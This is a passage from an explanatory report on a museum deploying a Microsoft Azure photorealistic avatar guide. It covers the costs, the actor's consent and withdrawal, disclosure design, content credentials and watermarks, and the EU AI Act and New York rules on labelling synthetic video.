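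The museum could also reduce the cost of the live guide by playing a local video while the avatar is idle, as Microsoft suggests. If 60 visitors a day each talked to the guide for two minutes, and the museum paid for the avatar only during those conversations, it would use 3,120 minutes a month, a quarter of the original figure. Deleting the deployment whenever the museum is closed would cut hosting to 208 hours a month, though someone would have to deploy the avatar again every morning.

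The price in dollars depends on the customer's agreement with Microsoft, the purchase date and the exchange rate, according to Microsoft's price list, *Enterprise-grade voice intelligence you can trust at global scale*. 4K video has its own rates. For a custom photo avatar, Microsoft charges a fee per avatar instead of charging for training hours and lists no hosting charge, so it could be the cheaper choice for a live guide on a small screen.

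Older cost figures are unreliable for budgeting. Shaarawy (2024) asked about costs in the Microsoft support forum post *Questions about Using Microsoft's Custom Text-to-Speech Avatar Service*, and another user replied that the application form mentioned a fee of $2,048. Microsoft has since introduced self-service training.

Copying the actor's voice through voice sync should add little to the museum's costs. Microsoft charges the same for it as for personal voice and stores the voice free. Creating a personal voice is free in the August 2026 price list, so the museum would pay only for the text that the synced voice reads. A professional voice usually takes another 20 to 40 compute hours to train for a single speaking style and has its own hosting charge. The museum must also pay for the studio and, if it follows Microsoft's advice, the actor.

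### If the actor changes their mind

If the actor no longer wants to be the museum's guide after two years, what happens will depend largely on the contract, and also on any rights the actor has under local law. Microsoft's old speech code required customers who offered personal voice to outside users to let those users remove their voices at any time, through a "reasonable and straightforward process", but it had no equivalent requirement for avatar talent.

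Synthesia offers more to the actors behind its stock avatars. They can opt out of new videos at any time, and the company then deletes their avatars from its platform. Synthesia can promise this more easily because it deals with these actors itself, whereas Microsoft's customers hire their own.

Even a cooperative museum would have to delete several things. Removing the deployment stops the hosting charges but leaves the model, which the museum could deploy again. The museum must delete the model and the training footage separately. It must also find and delete the finished videos on its screens, website and social media accounts, since deleting the model does not affect them.

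Microsoft may still keep a copy of the model "for as long as necessary", though it says it will use the copy only to protect the security and integrity of its AI services. It also keeps the consent recording and the actor's profile data for as long as that purpose requires. There are good reasons to keep them, since the recording could help settle a dispute over whether the actor agreed, and the copy of the model could help Microsoft investigate a suspicious video. But Microsoft sets no time limit, so it could still have a working model of the actor's face after the actor's contract ends, and the museum cannot delete it.

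Microsoft gives better advice on withdrawal for people with speech disorders who use synthetic voices to communicate. It suggests that their contracts cover how long the customer may use the voice, who owns or licenses it, how to delete the model and how to prevent unauthorised access. The museum's actor should ask for the same terms and a deadline for taking down old videos, and should know before signing that Microsoft may keep its own copy.

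## Telling viewers that the video is synthetic

Visitors may not know that the museum's guide is synthetic unless the museum tells them. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct requires customers to disclose that voices, images and video are synthetic, for both standard and custom avatars, so that people are unlikely to think they are dealing with a real person or watching authentic footage. The disclosure should also make it hard for users to fool others, which matters if visitors can download a video and post it elsewhere.

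The code requires that viewers be made aware the video is synthetic but leaves the wording to the customer. A line of small print that most visitors miss would not comply. In its transparency note, Microsoft suggests "The voice and image in this video are AI-generated", either as text or spoken at the start. Microsoft also asks for particular care with avatars of well-known people, because viewers judge information partly by who delivers it.

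If children may use the avatar, the disclosure should be clear enough for their parents to decide whether to let them. This is simple in an app that a parent installs. In a museum's entrance hall, a seven-year-old may reach the avatar before her parents do, so the museum would need both a sign at the door and a disclosure that she can understand.

### How prominent the disclosure should be

Microsoft's *Disclosure design patterns for synthetic voices*, written mainly with voice assistants in mind, assumes that the customer has already assessed whether its product needs "High Disclosure" or "Low Disclosure". High Disclosure means at least one explicit statement that the voice is synthetic, supported by implicit cues from the start. Low Disclosure means that disclosure "may be minimal or unnecessary".

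The low level is hard to reconcile with the code of conduct, which has no exemption for low-stakes content. Perhaps viewers can sometimes tell from context that a video is synthetic. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, an article about its custom voice feature, gives the example of Bugs Bunny, who everyone knows is fictional, however real a conversation with him feels. A photorealistic guide in ordinary clothes offers no such clue, so the museum should choose the high level.

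The explicit patterns include an introduction before the experience begins, explaining that the voice is artificial, where it came from and what the system can do. When there is no screen, a spoken introduction is enough, and the actor can deliver it in the first person. For recordings, Microsoft suggests a byline next to the player. It also recommends a link to a plain explanation outside the terms of use and, for young children, a simple question to check whether a parent has read the disclosure.

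Microsoft also counts customisation as disclosure, reasoning that people who adjust a voice to their liking must already understand that it is not a real person. This reasoning is doubtful for a museum, where a visitor who picks Japanese from a menu could easily think she was choosing between recordings of human guides.

Implicit patterns are cues such as a distinctive sound, light or animation, which people learn to associate with a machine if the customer uses them consistently. Sample questions that show what the system can handle also help, as do prepared replies to personal questions. Microsoft sensibly advises using these cues "rather than aim for a very human-like avatar", but Azure's avatars are very human-like by design. The realistic face makes the cues less effective, so the museum has to rely mostly on telling visitors that the guide is synthetic.

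Microsoft considers the first encounter the best time to disclose, but it also recommends giving information on request and reminding users that they are dealing with AI when it fails. If the guide misunderstands a question about the Roman rooms, for example, it could say that it is an AI system and direct the visitor to a member of staff.

### Content credentials

All these disclosures depend on the customer adding them and on later users leaving them in place. Microsoft also adds two technical marks. The first, content credentials, is a signed record attached to the video file, based on an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

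Microsoft describes two fields in the record. "Generator" always contains "Microsoft Azure Text To Speech Avatar Service", and "when" gives the time the service created the credentials. Neither field identifies the museum, the actor or the script. The credentials can show that a clip came from Azure, but not who ordered it or whether the person on screen consented.

C2PA ties the record to the video file with a hash, a short string of digits computed from the file's data, to stop a forger from copying the record onto a different video. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. Microsoft signs the record, including the hash, with a secret key. Anyone checking the video recomputes the hash and tests the signature with Microsoft's public certificate. If someone has altered a frame, the hashes do not match. If the forger also replaces the hash in the record, the signature fails,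 because only the holder of the secret key can make a valid new one.

This makes tampering visible, but it cannot stop anyone from deleting the whole record, which leaves an ordinary video with no sign that it ever had credentials. Microsoft's code forbids customers from detecting credentials in order to remove or alter them. But it does not bind a stranger who downloads the museum's video, and an employee who accidentally loses the credentials while shortening a clip has probably not broken it.

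In 2024, anyone who wanted to verify an avatar video had to email Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Content credentials*. By November 2025, people could check a video themselves by uploading it to a public website, Content Credentials Verify, or by using open-source tools. Only batch videos in MP4 format still carried credentials, so live conversations and batch videos in other formats had none.

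### The watermark

The watermark is in the video itself, so it remains if someone strips the attached record. Microsoft says it adds one to avatar output automatically and mentions no exception for live video. A detector can use the watermark to identify a video as made with Azure's avatar feature. The watermark for personal voice, Microsoft's feature for copying a voice from a short sample, also identifies which voice the customer used.

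As of July 2025, only users whom Microsoft approved could check for the avatar watermark, and they had to request access by email. Microsoft does not explain in its transparency note who qualifies. One reasonable argument for restricting access is that a forger with a public detector could keep altering a clip until the detector stopped finding the mark. But the restriction shuts out most people who would want to check a suspicious clip. Graphika traced the Wolf News anchors with reverse image searches that anyone could have run, but an investigator with an Azure clip that had lost its credentials would need Microsoft's permission to look for the watermark.

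A negative result would not prove that a clip was real either, because another company's software could have made it.

### The recorded tour

For the downloadable tour, the avatar could begin, "Hello. I'm an AI-generated guide. I look and sound like an actor who agreed to this, and the museum's curators wrote my script." The museum should put the same words in the subtitles for deaf visitors and translate them for the Japanese version. A caption reading "AI-generated guide" should stay on screen for the whole video, because people may start watching halfway through.

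Adding that caption with ordinary editing software can destroy the credentials, because the software writes a new file and Microsoft's record is then either missing or no longer matches the video. The spoken introduction avoids this problem because it is part of the script the museum sends to Azure. For the caption, the museum could use an editor that supports C2PA and signs its own record of the change. It could instead put the label beside the player on its website, but a downloaded copy would then have no visible label.

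Suppose the museum has used a C2PA editor, and a visitor downloads the finished MP4 and re-encodes it to make the file smaller. The picture will look much the same, but most ordinary software will drop the credentials. If the software copies them, they will fail the check because the video data has changed. The introduction and the caption will survive. The watermark may survive too, but compression removes fine detail, and Microsoft does not say in its transparency note how much compression or cropping the watermark can withstand.

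Cropping the bottom of the picture to fit a phone screen would remove a caption placed there, and cutting the first ten seconds would remove the avatar's introduction of itself. Either edit alone would leave one of the two disclosures in place, but a clip with both edits might have neither.

Social media platforms usually re-encode uploads to produce smaller copies for slower connections. A platform could read the credentials first and show viewers its own label, but the museum should not count on this. In the worst case, the only mark left on a clip is a watermark that hardly anyone can check. The museum should switch on the platform's AI label if there is one, then download the published copy and run it through the verification website.

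### The live guide

Visitors could mistake the live guide for an employee on a video call. *Disclosure By Design*, a January 2026 paper, describes a "steady erosion of cues" that might show people whether they are talking to a human or a machine. The paper covers conversational AI in general, and a lifelike face that smiles while it listens removes one more cue.

The avatar could introduce itself by saying, "Hello, I'm the museum's AI guide. A computer writes my answers, so I can make mistakes. The staff at the desk can help too." It should repeat this at the start of each conversation, because the next visitor will not have heard it. A permanent caption such as "AI guide, not a live person" would inform people who arrive mid-conversation.

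Visitors will probably ask the guide whether it is real. The museum should prepare a fixed reply in every language the guide speaks, because this answer is too important to leave to the language model that normally writes the guide's answers. This follows Microsoft's advice to write default responses for personal questions.

| | Recorded tour, as an MP4 | Live guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken introduction | Once, at the start | At the start of each conversation |
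| Caption | Throughout | Throughout |
| Content credentials | Yes, but editing or re-encoding can remove them | No |
| Watermark | Yes | Probably, since Microsoft mentions no exception |
| Who can check the technical marks | Anyone for credentials, approved users for the watermark | Approved users only |

A visitor can also film the live guide on a phone and post the clip. The clip would have no content credentials from Microsoft, and the watermark would have to survive being filmed from a screen. The caption is the best protection here, so the museum should place it close to the avatar's face, where it is hard to leave out of the shot.

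### What a label tells viewers

Microsoft says that disclosure increases trust in the organisation behind a video, but it offers no evidence for this in its transparency note. In *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, the American privacy group EPIC expects a clear label to work more like a warning that the information may be false. Either effect could be a problem, because a label that lowers trust might make visitors doubt an accurate tour, and one that raises trust would also help a careless museum whose guide gets its dates wrong.

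EPIC gives disclosures two limited goals, "viewer autonomy and the creation of evidence". On this view, a label succeeds if visitors know what they are watching and can decide what to make of it, but the curators still have to check the dates.

### The European Union's AI Act

Disclosure is also a legal duty in the European Union, where Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one for professional purposes.

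Providers must mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendments gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December to comply with this one duty. Microsoft launched the avatar service before August, so it qualified for the extension, which has now ended.

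The Commission wants these marks to be "effective, reliable, robust and interoperable". Content credentials are a good start for recorded MP4s, although they are not very robust. It is more doubtful that live video meets the standard. Unless Microsoft has extended credentials to live video since November 2025, it has to rely on the watermark there, and only approved users can try the detector. That restriction fits poorly with a rule meant to make synthetic content detectable. Microsoft may have changed its marks or opened the detector to meet the deadline.

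The museum, as a deployer, must label deepfakes clearly by the time viewers first see them. It cannot rely on Microsoft's hidden marks, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools. Under the Commission's definition of a deepfake, the person shown need not exist, as long as someone like that plausibly could, but the content must falsely appear authentic. A stock avatar or an invented Victorian curator can count as a deepfake, and the actor's consent does not exempt the museum's guide from labelling.

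The right disclosure also depends on context, including what the audience expects. If the museum put its avatar in an obviously fictional film about a Roman senator, it could disclose that the avatar is synthetic in a way that did not spoil the film. That exception applies less clearly to an avatar guide that presents facts about the collection, which should carry a normal label. Videos made before 2 August 2026 do not need to be labelled retroactively, though the Commission encourages it.

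Because the live guide holds two-way conversations, its provider must also make sure people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission says to read that exception narrowly. A museum that has a guide built and runs it under its own name may count as the provider, so it should not assume that Microsoft is responsible for this.

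Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with allowances for smaller companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The museum could consult the EU's voluntary code of practice, which covers how to label deepfakes and comes with free icons, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### New York's advertising law

New York's law applies only to advertising. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires businesses that knowingly use a "synthetic performer" in an advertisement to disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) says the law took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies whether or not the advertisement is misleading.

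The law defines a synthetic performer as a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performance but is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". An advertisement with the invented Victorian curator would need a disclosure, but one with the hired actor's avatar might not if viewers could recognise him. The law does not specify whether an actor whom few people know counts as recognisable, so the museum would be wise to disclose anyway.

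Microsoft applies its strictest controls to copies of real people, whereas New York's rule doesn't cover recognisable performers. They may still be protected, because the law doesn't change existing rights under New York's civil rights law.

The New York law also exempts advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. If the museum filmed the actor in English and used AI to dub the advertisement into Japanese, the law would not require it to disclose this. The exemption would not cover an invented avatar reading a Japanese script, because there would be no human performance to translate.
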